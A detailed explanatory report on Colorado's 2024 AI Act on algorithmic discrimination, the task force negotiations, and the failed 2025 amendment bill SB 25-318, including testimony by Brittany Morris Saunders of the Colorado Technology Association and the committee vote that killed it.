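# Brittany Morris Saunders, the Colorado Technology Association and the failed 2025 effort to amend the Colorado AI Act

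## The 2024 law and the promise to revise it

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to enact a broad law, the Colorado AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205), on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis asked for changes on the day he signed it, but a bill to make them, SB 25-318, failed in May 2025. Brittany Morris Saunders, who runs a statewide trade association for technology companies, was among those who testified against that bill. Lawmakers then moved the law's start date to the end of June 2026, a delay that the trade group CCIA (2025) supported. In 2026 Polis signed a replacement, and the 2024 law never took effect (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

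Saunders is president and chief executive of the Colorado Technology Association (CTA), a nonprofit that represents more than 300 companies, according to The Business Times' *Colorado Tech Association names new executive*. She was due to start in December 2023, coming from Amazon, where she was head of community affairs. The Colorado Technology Association's *Board of Directors* page lists people from Comcast Business, PwC and FirstBank alongside software executives, so CTA's constituency takes in companies that mainly use AI as well as companies that build it. In a House hearing on 4 May 2024 two witnesses for CTA asked legislators to amend SB 24-205, not to reject it, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) records. CTA was still unhappy after the bill passed. On 16 May it sent Polis a letter, which it shared with The Colorado Sun (2024), calling the lawmaking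 "rushed" and many of the requirements vague. CTA warned that the definition of AI could describe all software, and that consumers would be able to appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse". (The Consumer Technology Association, which urged Polis to reject the bill, is a separate organization with the same initials.)

### What the law required

Nearly all of the Act's duties depended on the term "consequential decision". The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined this as a decision with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident got education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. An AI system was high-risk if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in making one.

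The "substantial factor" test was broad. An AI output met it if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome, and no one had to show that it did. For example, if an employer with 200 staff licensed software to rank job applicants, and a recruiter read the ranking before choosing whom to interview, the software would be a high-risk system. The recruiter would still make the choice, but the ranking would inform it and could change it.

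The Act did not cover some systems, such as those meant only for a narrow procedural task. It also excluded a long list of technologies, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and chatbots with a policy against discriminatory content, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

The Act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful differential treatment or impact, on grounds such as age, disability, race or sex, that results from the use of an AI system. Developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use high-risk ones, had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. "Reasonable care" is open to interpretation, but a company that carried out the specific tasks in the Act, and followed any rules the attorney general added, gained a rebuttable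 presumption that it had used such care. The attorney general could still present evidence to the contrary, but the company did not have to start by proving that it had been careful.

For a developer those tasks were mostly paperwork for its customers. The maker of the hiring software would have had to give the employer:

- an account of the software's foreseeable uses and its known harmful ones;
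- a summary of the types of data used to train it;
- its known limitations, including risks of discrimination;
- a description of how the maker had tested it, and of how people should use and monitor it;
- whatever else the employer needed to complete an impact assessment.

The developer also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If its own testing showed that a system had probably caused discrimination, or a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination, the developer had 90 days to disclose the risk to the attorney general and all known deployers. It could withhold trade secrets from all these disclosures.

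The employer, as deployer, had to run a risk management program that was reasonable given the employer's size and a recognized standard, such as the framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had to complete an impact assessment, a written review of the system's purpose, data, discrimination risks and safeguards. It had to repeat this assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. In a separate annual review, it had to check that the system was not causing discrimination. It also had to post a public statement about the high-risk systems it used and notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering any discrimination.

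The employer also had to tell applicants, before the decision, that it was using a high-risk system and for what purpose. If it turned an applicant down, it had to give the main reasons, including how far the system had contributed and what data it had processed, and a chance to correct wrong personal data. The applicant could also appeal, with review by a human if that was technically feasible. CTA had correctly read the law as allowing an appeal of any adverse decision in which a high-risk system played a part, even without any sign of discrimination.

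Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees were exempt from the risk program, the impact assessment and the public statement, provided that they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended and passed on to consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. They still had to use reasonable care, send notices and hear appeals. The exemption did not cover small developers, so a ten-person startup selling a high-risk system had the same documentation duties as Microsoft, which partly explains why local founders were so prominent among the bill's critics.

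Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so individuals could not sue under it. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under state consumer law. A company had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework. This defense was narrower than an opportunity to cure, which gives a company a set period to fix a violation and avoid a penalty. The Act's duties were to begin on 1 February 2026.

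### A signature with reservations

The bill had gone through the legislature in four weeks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it entered the Senate on 10 April and won final passage on 8 May, the last day of the session, 41–22 in the House and 28–7 in the Senate. Its main sponsor, Democratic Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills for the two states, but the Connecticut bill died after that state's governor threatened a veto. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that the Polis administration was among those urging Rodriguez to settle for a task force instead, but he went ahead alone.

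Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 (some news reports wrongly say June) and set out his doubts in a statement to legislators. He objected that the law created a "complex compliance regime", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Colorado enacts first-in-the-nation comprehensive AI guardrails* (2024), and that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation and competition. His more basic objection was that the bill regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent", whereas discrimination law generally targets intentional conduct. He asked legislators to reexamine that idea before 2026, and asked industry and other stakeholders to "fine tune the provisions", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024).

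He overstated the contrast somewhat. US employment and housing law already applied to some practices that unintentionally harm a protected group, and the Act covered only treatment or impact that was "unlawful". The Act's bigger change was to require companies to look for such effects in advance and write down what they found.

Business groups saw the statement as a chance to seek changes. A week after the signing, sixteen organizations, including the technology lobby TechNet and the Colorado Hospital Association, wrote to Polis that the bill was "not ready for implementation". In their letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), they asked for talks through a legislative task force. They also wrote that Colorado companies had watched Connecticut's amendments that spring to learn what would appear in their own bill a week or two later. CTA did not sign the letter.

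Consumer advocates also wanted revisions, but to make the law stricter. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that the enforcement provisions were very weak, the small business exemption was "way too broad" and the trade secret exemption was open to abuse. He still thought the bill was as good as he could have hoped for.

On 13 June 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez signed an open letter promising a process to revise the law before it took effect. They named four changes. They would narrow the definition of AI to the most high-risk systems. They would focus the rules on developers of those systems rather than on smaller companies that use AI within ordinary third-party software. They would replace proactive disclosure with traditional enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after the fact.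 And they would clarify that a consumer's right of appeal meant a right to complain to the attorney general. They also promised to consider other ways to make the state welcoming to innovation, especially for early-stage companies, and said they were open to delaying the law so that it could match rules elsewhere.

The proposed changes went well beyond fine-tuning. The Act let a rejected applicant appeal to the company, with human review where feasible. The letter would have replaced that appeal with a complaint to the attorney general, which is a different right, but it presented the change as a clarification. Dropping proactive disclosure would have removed much of the paperwork just described. All four changes addressed complaints from business rather than Scherer's. Still, the three officials had promised only a process and a direction, with no bill text or votes behind them, and neither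 of the House sponsors, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, had signed the letter.

### The task force

Legislators had already created a formal venue for the talks in the same 2024 session. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024), which became law on 6 June, turned an older task force on facial recognition into an Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. The new task force had 26 seats, with appointments divided among legislative leaders of both parties and the governor, who filled six. The bill reserved seats for labor, civil liberties, disability and consumer groups as well as for developers, deployers and small businesses, and required a report by 1 February 2025.

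Rodriguez chaired the task force, with Titone as vice chair. The business members included Saunders, Ruthie Barko of TechNet, Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Jon Nordmark, chief executive of the software company Iterate.ai. Nordmark was a CTA board member and had been one of CTA's two witnesses in May. On the other side were Scherer, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado and Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation. Forseth, however, had testified against SB 24-205 in May.

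The task force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. On 20 December it heard joint business proposals from CTA, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber, which Champoux (2024) presented in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, and then a panel with Scherer and Gedye. The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), published in February, contains no draft amendments. It sorts the disputed parts of the law by how close the members were to agreement.

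On a handful of changes they saw apparent consensus. They called these "relatively minor" and gave no examples, which suggests how little was settled.

On other issues, people agreed that a concern was valid but disagreed about how to fix it. These included the timing of impact assessments and the definition of a consequential decision. Companies wanted to know more exactly which decisions counted, and the task force wanted any new wording to keep covering uses of AI that significantly affect consumers and workers.

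Other disputes were harder to settle because the provisions depended on one another. Agreement on a new definition of algorithmic discrimination, for instance, might depend on what developers and deployers would have to do to prevent it and who would enforce that duty. A group that conceded the definition first could lose its leverage over the duty. A few disputes might have disappeared once others were settled. If everyone accepted impact assessments at fixed intervals, for example, the dispute over what counts as a "substantial modification" could become irrelevant.

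The task force said it could make no substantive recommendation on the remaining issues, where members firmly disagreed. They could not agree even on whether the law should include a duty of reasonable care. They also disagreed about the meaning of "substantial factor", the small business exemption, an opportunity to cure, trade secrets, the consumer's right to appeal, the attorney general's rule-making power and possibly the start date.

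In the letter of June 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had said they would change the law's reach, the burden on smaller deployers and the right of appeal. Eight months later, these were among the questions on which the two sides were furthest apart. The task force recommended that the talks go on "in the coming weeks and months", when the 2025 session had about three months left.

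## What industry asked for and what SB 25-318 offered

Both sides put their demands in writing before the task force reported. On 10 December 2024, thirteen labor, consumer and civil rights groups urged legislators to keep the Act's main protections and add stronger ones, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Coalition of Advocates Calling for Pro-Consumer Updates* (2024). The groups included the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO, Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Ten days later, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce gave the task force 17 pages of draft amendments, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024).

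The coalition presented its case the same morning, in slides titled *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. It said that labor and consumer groups had also opposed the original 2024 bill, and that many provisions business disliked were already compromises. It warned that if legislators reopened them, it would push for changes in the other direction.

Rodriguez and Titone introduced SB 25-318 on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended. The Denver Gazette's *Colorado Senate introduces bill aimed at fixing 2024 artificial intelligence* reported that Rodriguez said the bill was far from the finished product. The 36-page bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), drew on both sides' drafts.

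### Discrimination and the duty of care

The business groups wanted "algorithmic discrimination" to mean a violation of existing state or federal anti-discrimination law. They thought the 2024 wording, "unlawful differential treatment or impact", could be vague. The bill adopted their approach, added local law and named six statutes, including the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The change was modest because the 2024 definition already covered only unlawful treatment or impact.

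The duty of reasonable care mattered more. The business groups were willing to keep it, but only for known risks, not "reasonably foreseeable" ones. They also wanted the certainty of a law that "deemed" a company to have used reasonable care if it carried out the Act's specific tasks, instead of granting it a rebuttable presumption.

The coalition thought the duty was too weak. It argued that discrimination law prohibits discrimination whether or not anyone took care to prevent it, and that a single biased system could violate the rights of thousands or millions of people. It asked for a flat ban on selling or using discriminatory AI decision systems.

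SB 25-318 would have repealed the duty for both developers and deployers without replacing it with a ban, which went further than the business groups had requested in writing. Existing discrimination law would still have applied to AI systems, but the Act itself would have required only specific tasks such as keeping documents, sending notices and hearing appeals.

One of those tasks, the impact assessment, would have become less frequent but longer. The business groups wanted assessments no more than once a year. The bill dropped the extra assessment after a substantial modification and deleted the definition of that term, which made the dispute over the definition irrelevant, as the task force had thought possible. But besides discrimination, deployers would have had to examine risks to accessibility for pregnant, breastfeeding or disabled people, and the risks of deceptive trade practices,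 breaches of the Colorado Privacy Act, and violations of labor law, including the right to organize. Most of the wording of these additions came almost verbatim from the coalition's slides.

### How much the AI had to matter

The business groups had not settled on a definition of "substantial factor", and their draft marked that proposal "pending further review". Ruthie Barko said the following May that TechNet's members had hoped to limit the test to decisions made without human review, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. The December draft did propose exempting systems that perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment. That exemption could have covered the applicant-ranking software described earlier, because the software ranks applicants before the recruiter judges them.

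The coalition said a narrower test would "eviscerate" the law. People usually cannot tell that a company is using AI to judge them, and companies have reasons not to tell them. If the law applied only when AI dominated a decision, a company could decide for itself that its tool fell short and disclose nothing, and outsiders would not know there was anything to challenge.

The coalition's example was New York City's ordinance on AI in hiring, which covers only tools that largely replace human judgment. Researchers found that employers had almost totally ignored it. The coalition blamed weak enforcement as well as the narrow definition, so the New York case does not show how much harm the definition did by itself.

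SB 25-318 would have kept the "substantial factor" test for deciding which systems were high-risk and when consumers had to receive notices and explanations. But the risk management program, the impact assessment, and the rights to correct data and to appeal would have applied only if the system made the decision or was its "principal basis". A system was the principal basis if a company used its output "without meaningful human involvement". Human involvement was meaningful if a person gave real consideration to the data or output and had authority to change or influence the result. The law firm BCLP, in *Proposed Amendments to the Colorado AI Act*, called this test "materially narrower" than the existing standard.

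This partly answered the coalition's argument. A company would still have judged for itself whether its staff were meaningfully involved, and a recruiter who approved every ranking after a glance might have met that standard. But applicants would have known about the tool, and the notice would have had to describe what the staff did.

The bill would also have narrowed some categories of consequential decision. It limited housing decisions to those about a primary residence, as the business groups had asked, but did not adopt their request to limit employment decisions to hiring, promotion, termination and pay. According to the nonpartisan Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318* (2025), the state probation service's computer systems would no longer have counted as high-risk, which would have saved about $72,000 in the first year.

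### Explanations and appeals

The business groups wanted to replace consumers' right to appeal adverse decisions with a chance to report concerns to the attorney general, who could look for patterns and decide what to investigate. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had proposed much the same in June 2024. The business draft also dropped the right to correct wrong data and limited the explanation of an adverse decision to saying that AI had been a substantial factor and identifying the system.

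The coalition wanted to keep the appeal and remove an exception for cases where an appeal was "not in the best interest of the consumer". It did not see why the company should make that judgment. It also wanted explanations that people could act on, as in Minnesota's privacy law, which lets consumers learn what they could have done to get a different result.

SB 25-318 kept the appeal and removed the best-interest exception, but few people would have been able to appeal. They could have done so only if the decision rested on incorrect personal data or on unlawful information or inferences. They could not have appealed a decision about an opportunity with an end date set in advance, or a "competitive" decision, in which one person's success necessarily meant another's rejection, as with the last opening for a job. Most people who lost a job or an apartment to another applicant would therefore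 have had no appeal.

The bill would, by contrast, have required much fuller notices. Before a decision, the deployer would have had to name the system and its developer, explain which personal aspects the system evaluated, how, and why they were relevant, and give people with disabilities enough information to request an accommodation. After an adverse decision, it would have had 30 days to give the main reasons and the categories and sources of data that had counted against the person. A deployer that could not make these disclosures accurately could not have used the system. The coalition had proposed a similar rule for decisions that a company could not explain. The bill did not, however, require deployers to tell people how to get a better result.

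### Cure, self-reporting and records

CTA and its partners wanted the attorney general to notify a company of a violation before suing and give it 90 days to fix the problem. They argued that the law should encourage compliance and not punish "good faith actors" who missed a technical requirement of a new law. The coalition also proposed narrowing the existing defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations, so that it covered only inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 consumers and that reasonable diligence could not have uncovered.

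The bill came much closer to the coalition's version and gave no notice period. To use the defense, a company would have had to fix the violation within seven days of discovering it and show that the violation was inadvertent, did not result from negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 consumers. The 2024 law set no deadline or cap. The company would also have had to be otherwise in compliance, and violations discovered through user feedback would no longer have qualified. The bill required all of these conditions, although BCLP's summary presents some as alternatives. A company could therefore almost never have used the defense for a flaw in a tool that screened thousands of applicants.

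The business groups got more of what they wanted on self-reporting. They argued that making a company report itself could be "legally problematic", and the bill repealed the reporting duties of both deployers and developers. A developer that found discrimination in its software would therefore no longer have had a specific duty to warn the companies using it, although the groups' stated objection was only to reports to the attorney general.

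The business groups also wanted the attorney general to have "reasonable cause" to suspect a violation before he could demand a company's records. The bill kept his power to demand them without reasonable cause, starting in January 2027, and required both developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years after they stopped selling or using a system. The groups had also asked that he not be allowed to add requirements through his rules. The bill left him that power and let him clarify what counted as a consequential decision.

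Trade secrets had been a "red line" for the coalition in 2024. The original bill that year would have let companies withhold anything they considered confidential or proprietary, but the final law protected only trade secrets, information that other laws protect and, for developers, security risks. The business groups now asked for the broader wording again. SB 25-318 left it out and required a company that withheld information to say so, give its reason and hand over the rest. The coalition had also asked that consumers and local district attorneys be able to sue, but the bill kept enforcement with the attorney general alone.

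### Exemptions and dates

The business groups asked for a one-year delay, to February 2027. The bill would have moved most duties to 1 January 2027 and barred the attorney general from investigating or enforcing the act until then. Consumer notices would have been due sooner, on 1 May 2026.

The business groups had not finished their proposals on exemptions for small companies either. The coalition thought the existing threshold of 50 employees was too high, and that no exemption should cover a company that used AI on large numbers of consumers. The bill would have raised the threshold to 500 employees worldwide from January 2027, then lowered it to 250 in April 2028 and to 100 in April 2029. A subsidiary would have had to count its affiliates' staff if an affiliate supplied or paid for the system.

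Exempt deployers would not have had to run a risk program, publish a statement, or offer corrections or appeals. But they apparently would have had to complete impact assessments, which the 2024 law had excused them from. The web version of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, appears to strike assessments from the list of waived duties, although the clause on assessments still refers to the exemption. The fiscal note describes the exemption as covering disclosures and appeals, which fits this reading. If this reading is right, a 30-person company that used software to make its decisions would have gained a new duty.

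SB 25-318 would have given small developers, whom the 2024 law had not exempted, some relief from April 2027 to March 2030. They could have skipped the public statement and some of the documentation if they had raised less than $10 million, earned less than $5 million a year and operated for less than five years, and if their customers used the systems for no more than 10,000 consequential decisions a year. That cap would have fallen to 2,500 by the final year. Titone had argued in January that a company's impact should matter more than its size, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*, and the cap followed that idea.

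An exemption for hiring could have mattered most. Under the PDF text, an employer that used AI only to recruit outside candidates would have been free of every deployer duty if it used the tool as intended and passed on any suitable assessment from the developer. The exemption would have covered employers of any size from April 2026, then only those with fewer than 500 employees from April 2027, fewer than 250 from April 2029 and fewer than 15 from April 2030. The 200-person employer in the earlier example would have owed its applicants nothing under these rules until April 2030. The web version has a different clause, which sets no limit on size or time but still requires notice before a decision and an impact assessment.

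The bill narrowed other exemptions. The 2024 law exempted many systems that a federal agency had approved or that met federal standards. The business groups also wanted to exempt federally supervised mortgage entities, most creditors and companies that serve banks. The bill instead replaced the existing exemption with one covering only systems that federal law made necessary or that an agency had specifically approved for consequential decisions. It also repealed a vague exception for duties that "adversely" affect anyone's rights or freedoms, which the coalition had singled out as a loophole.

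### A property manager with 300 employees

Suppose a property manager with 300 employees buys a tool that scores rental applicants. The company uses the tool as the developer intended, does not train it on the company's own data, and shares the developer's impact assessment with applicants. It rejects anyone below a certain score without further review. The company would have had the following duties.

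| From | 2024 law | SB 25-318 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | Reasonable care; risk program; impact assessment and annual review; public statement; notice before each decision; reasons for a rejection, with correction and appeal; report of any discrimination to the attorney general | None yet |
| 1 May 2026 | Same | Fuller notice before each decision; reasons within 30 days of a rejection; correction; limited appeal |
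| 1 January 2027 | Same | Notices and reasons continue; correction and appeal stop; impact assessment and annual review apparently begin; attorney general can enforce |
| 1 April 2028 | Same | Exemption ends, so the risk program and public statement begin, and correction and limited appeal return |

The bill would have created rights to correction and appeal in May 2026, but its 500-employee exemption would not have started until January 2027. The attorney general could not have enforced these rights during those eight months. An applicant whom the tool rejected because of someone else's eviction record could have had a right to appeal in December 2026, lost it in January and regained it 15 months later.

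If a leasing agent seriously considered each score and could overrule it, the bill would have required the manager to provide only the notices and reasons, starting in May 2026, and the public statement, starting in April 2028. Under the 2024 law, the agent's involvement would have made no difference as long as the score could change the outcome.

### Did industry get 90% of what it wanted?

Colorado AFL-CIO lobbyist Kjersten Forseth told the Senate committee on 5 May, "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted" (quoted in The Colorado Sun, 2025). Her claim can be roughly checked against the slides Champoux presented for the business groups in December, which list 13 distinct requests, including those still under review.

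The bill met five of these requests in full or nearly so: an end to self-reporting, a start date in 2027, relief from the "substantial modification" rules, wider exemptions for small companies, and developer disclosures limited to intended uses. It partly met three, on the main definitions, the appeal and developers' documentation. It left out five: the 90-day cure period, the reasonable-cause rule, limits on the attorney general's rules, broader secrecy, and a guarantee that following a recognized risk framework would satisfy the law. If a partial concession counts as half, the bill met 50% of industry's requests.

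That count leaves out the repeal of the duty of care and the hiring exemption, two large concessions that were not on the list. For a mid-sized company whose staff reviewed AI outputs, the bill would have removed most of the cost of compliance, and Forseth's figure would be roughly right. But a company that relied on a federal exemption, or a very small one that left decisions to software, could have been worse off than under the 2024 law.

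All five refusals concerned how much companies had to disclose or how exposed they were to enforcement. The bill would have eased the Act's duties considerably but given businesses little protection if they failed to meet the rest. Even Weiser (2025), who would have enforced the law as attorney general, thought it still demanded too much. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, he called the bill "inadequate" and said impact assessments belonged with developers, not with the many organizations that merely used AI. The business groups' December draft had not gone that far.

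Forseth also said that the technology industry "could not agree amongst themselves" about how the state should regulate it. The December draft partly supports this, since it left "substantial factor" and the small business exemption, two of the provisions that mattered most to companies, for further review. Labor was not enthusiastic about the bill either. Forseth testified as neutral, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025).

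## How the bill died in May 2025

Forseth was one of nine witnesses when the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee took up SB 25-318 on the morning of 5 May 2025. None of them supported the bill. The hearing lasted 51 minutes, and at the end Rodriguez asked his colleagues to kill his own bill.

### The hearing

Rodriguez began by handing out an amendment, L.017, which the Colorado General Assembly's record of the hearing describes as a "strike below", meaning that it deletes a bill's text and substitutes a new one. According to The Sum & Substance, Rodriguez hinted that he would drop all the bill's changes and seek only to move the start of the 2024 law from February to April 2026. The Colorado Sun gave the new date as 14 April. The next session was due to open on 14 January, so the amendment would have given legislators three months to fix the law before it took effect, instead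 of 18 days.

Five witnesses opposed the bill outright. Saunders, Jon Nordmark, Annette Quintana and Michelle Bourgeois spoke for CTA, and Drea Modugno spoke for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. The Colorado General Assembly's record of another hearing lists Bourgeois as a witness for CASE, the state's association of school executives, so CTA's panel included at least one person who did not sell software.

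Three more business witnesses asked for amendments: Ruthie Barko of TechNet, Nathan Trail of the Information Technology Industry Council (a national trade group), and Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association. Forseth, for the AFL-CIO, was neutral. *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, says the committee also heard from supporters of the bill, but the official record lists no witnesses in favor.

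CTA took a harder line than TechNet, its partner on the December draft. Rodriguez asked Saunders whether the bill was an improvement. She replied that CTA had asked its board the same question, and would have sought amendments instead of opposing the bill if the directors had thought it was better.

This answer was surprising because CTA had been attacking the 2024 law for a year, and killing the bill would leave that law in place. Some companies would have been worse off under SB 25-318, as the previous section showed, but many would have had much less to do. CTA's position makes more sense if its board expected legislators to delay the law whatever happened to the bill, though Saunders did not say so.

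### Was Colorado alone?

Saunders asked the committee to delay the law until the end of 2026. She said that Colorado was still the only state with a law of this type, and that similar bills elsewhere had died in the legislature or been vetoed. This worried CTA because of Colorado's competitiveness, she said, "but even more so from a technical and implementation perspective".

She was largely right about the other states. Connecticut's bill had stalled in 2024 under the threat of a veto, and Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill in March 2025. Barko told the committee that six other states had stalled such legislation since Polis signed Colorado's. California is a weaker example. The Colorado Sun counted Governor Gavin Newsom's fall 2024 veto among the failures of similar bills, but the bill he vetoed, SB 1047, dealt with catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models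 and had little to do with who gets a job or a loan.

California and New York have since passed AI laws, but these also concern the most powerful models. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law on frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In May 2026 Rodriguez said Colorado was the only state to have passed legislation of its kind, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026).

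Saunders's first two points have held up well, but they do not show that the law was unworkable. A governor may veto a bill because companies threaten to leave, whether or not they would. Business leaders said technology accounted for $106 billion of Colorado's economic output and 10% of its jobs, The Sum & Substance reported. Those figures measure how much the state could lose, but not how much of it the law would have driven away. No company had yet had to comply, so everyone was relying on forecasts.

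### Card fraud and the attorney general's doubts

The bankers raised the most concrete technical objection. Waller said that credit card fraud had cost $275 million the year before, and that banks use computer systems to catch it. The bill exempted anti-fraud systems unless they made consequential decisions. She said the bill had also widened that term to include the denial of a good or service, so the law would cover every approved or declined card payment. A bank would then have had to send a notice each time it blocked a suspicious purchase.

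The 2024 law already attached the same condition to its exemption for anti-fraud technology. Waller objected to the wider definition. A bank could have argued that one declined payment does not materially affect a customer's access to financial services, but it would have had to rely on the attorney general agreeing. Barko raised the fraud problem too. An amendment could probably have fixed it, and the bankers had asked for amendments.

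Weiser, the attorney general, testified in writing. He wrote that legislators should delay the law by one year if they could not fix the bill's main problems before the session ended. He suggested that deployers might at first only have to disclose that they used AI in consequential decisions. He also wanted to exempt startups from impact assessments, using nearly the same limits on funding, revenue and age that SB 25-318 set for small developers.

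Weiser worried about the practical burden on his own office, saying that the duties on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" because deployers included many kinds of organization that were not ready for such requirements. His objection hurt the bill more than another complaint from business would have, because only he could have enforced it.

### Two votes in under a minute

When Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, realized Rodriguez would not offer L.017, he proposed his own amendment, L.014, to delay the law until 1 January 2027. The bill as introduced already used that date for most duties, so L.014 presumably offered the delay without the bill's other changes. It failed 3–4, with the three Republicans in favor and the four Democrats against.

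Thirty-nine seconds later, the committee voted 5–2 on Rodriguez's motion to postpone the bill indefinitely. The roll call in the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) shows that Larry Liston, who had just voted for Baisley's delay, joined the Democrats, while Baisley and Rod Pelton voted no. The committee never voted on L.017.

The committee heard witnesses, rejected an amendment and killed the bill. Some later accounts give the impression that it ran out of time. For instance, *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, wrongly states that the bill "was not considered" before the session ended.

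Little time remained, but Rodriguez's bill, SB 25-318, could still have passed with enough support. The Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025) shows that the committee that killed it approved another measure, SB 25-322, twelve minutes later. The full Senate gave SB 25-322 preliminary approval that day and passed it 35–0 the next, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025).

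### Why Rodriguez gave up

Rodriguez told the committee that he had realized "a couple of weeks ago" that the bill was not reaching a consensus. He introduced it anyway, hoping for a late breakthrough. He said that neither side was happy with the result, and that an industry "that's never been regulated" had fought it.

The witness list partly supports Rodriguez's account. Labor's lobbyist would not endorse the bill, even though labor had won fuller notices and a much narrower defense for companies. But all the open opposition at the hearing came from business. In 2026 Rodriguez put more of the blame on business, telling the same committee that the 2024 law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending on AI policy (News From The States, 2026). He was describing the law's fate over two years, so the remark is weak evidence of what changed his mind on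 5 May.

Forseth blamed divisions within industry. The business groups did split that morning, with five witnesses opposing the bill and three seeking amendments, but they differed more over tactics than aims. Barko had worked closely with CTA on proposals, and both groups thought the bill left too much of the 2024 law in place. A united request for specific amendments might have given Rodriguez something he could pass, provided the amendments did not turn labor against the bill.

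Companies complained that the bill came too late. Seth Sternberg, chief executive of the technology firm Honor and a member of the task force, called it "a last minute, poorly executed patch". His criticism was reasonable, since the bill was only a week old and problems such as Waller's needed longer to sort out. But lateness does not explain why the talks broke down over L.017, because any company could have understood a ten-week delay at once.

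By then the dispute was mainly about the date. Rodriguez was offering 14 April 2026, while Saunders, Weiser and Baisley all wanted the law to start around the beginning of 2027. Rodriguez did not object to 2027 in principle, because his own bill had used it for most duties and all enforcement. But that bill also gave consumer groups something in return for the delay. A delay alone would have given businesses the whole 2026 session to seek a weaker law without the pressure of a deadline.

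The disagreement over the date explains the outcome better than the other accounts do, but eight months would have mattered less if the two sides had been closer on the substance or had trusted each other more. The Colorado Sun also pointed to the date, reporting that Rodriguez came to the hearing planning to offer April and that CTA's opposition appeared to change his mind.

### The rescue attempt

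The decision seems to have surprised Polis, who told The Colorado Sun that afternoon that he did not "have an update on it yet". Later that day he sent legislators a letter asking them to delay the law until January 2027. Weiser signed it too, as did Denver mayor Mike Johnston, US senator Michael Bennet and US representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen, all Democrats. Rodriguez, who had signed the June 2024 open letter with Polis and Weiser, did not sign this one.

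The House had finished work at about 5 p.m., so it was too late to start a new bill. Supporters of a delay needed one that was already moving, and on Tuesday 6 May they chose SB 25-322. By then it dealt with discovery, the exchange of evidence, in lawsuits brought by the attorney general. Its title mentioned consumer protection and the attorney general, and Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) explained that both terms also fitted the AI law.

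Representative William Lindstedt almost certainly moved the amendment, although Colorado Politics credits Representative Shannon Bird, the bill's House sponsor. The official text, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2025), bears Lindstedt's name. *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025), a Denver Post story republished by Government Technology, also names him and says that Bird spoke in support.

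His amendment cut the words about discovery from the bill's title and moved nearly all of the AI law's dates to 1 January 2027. It kept the 1 February 2026 date for one duty, the rule that AI systems must tell consumers they are dealing with AI, but would also have required those systems to disclose that they were "the principal basis for a consequential decision". Read literally, this would have made an ordinary customer service chatbot tell consumers it was deciding something important. The drafters presumably meant only systems that did make such decisions, but the wording shows how quickly they were working.

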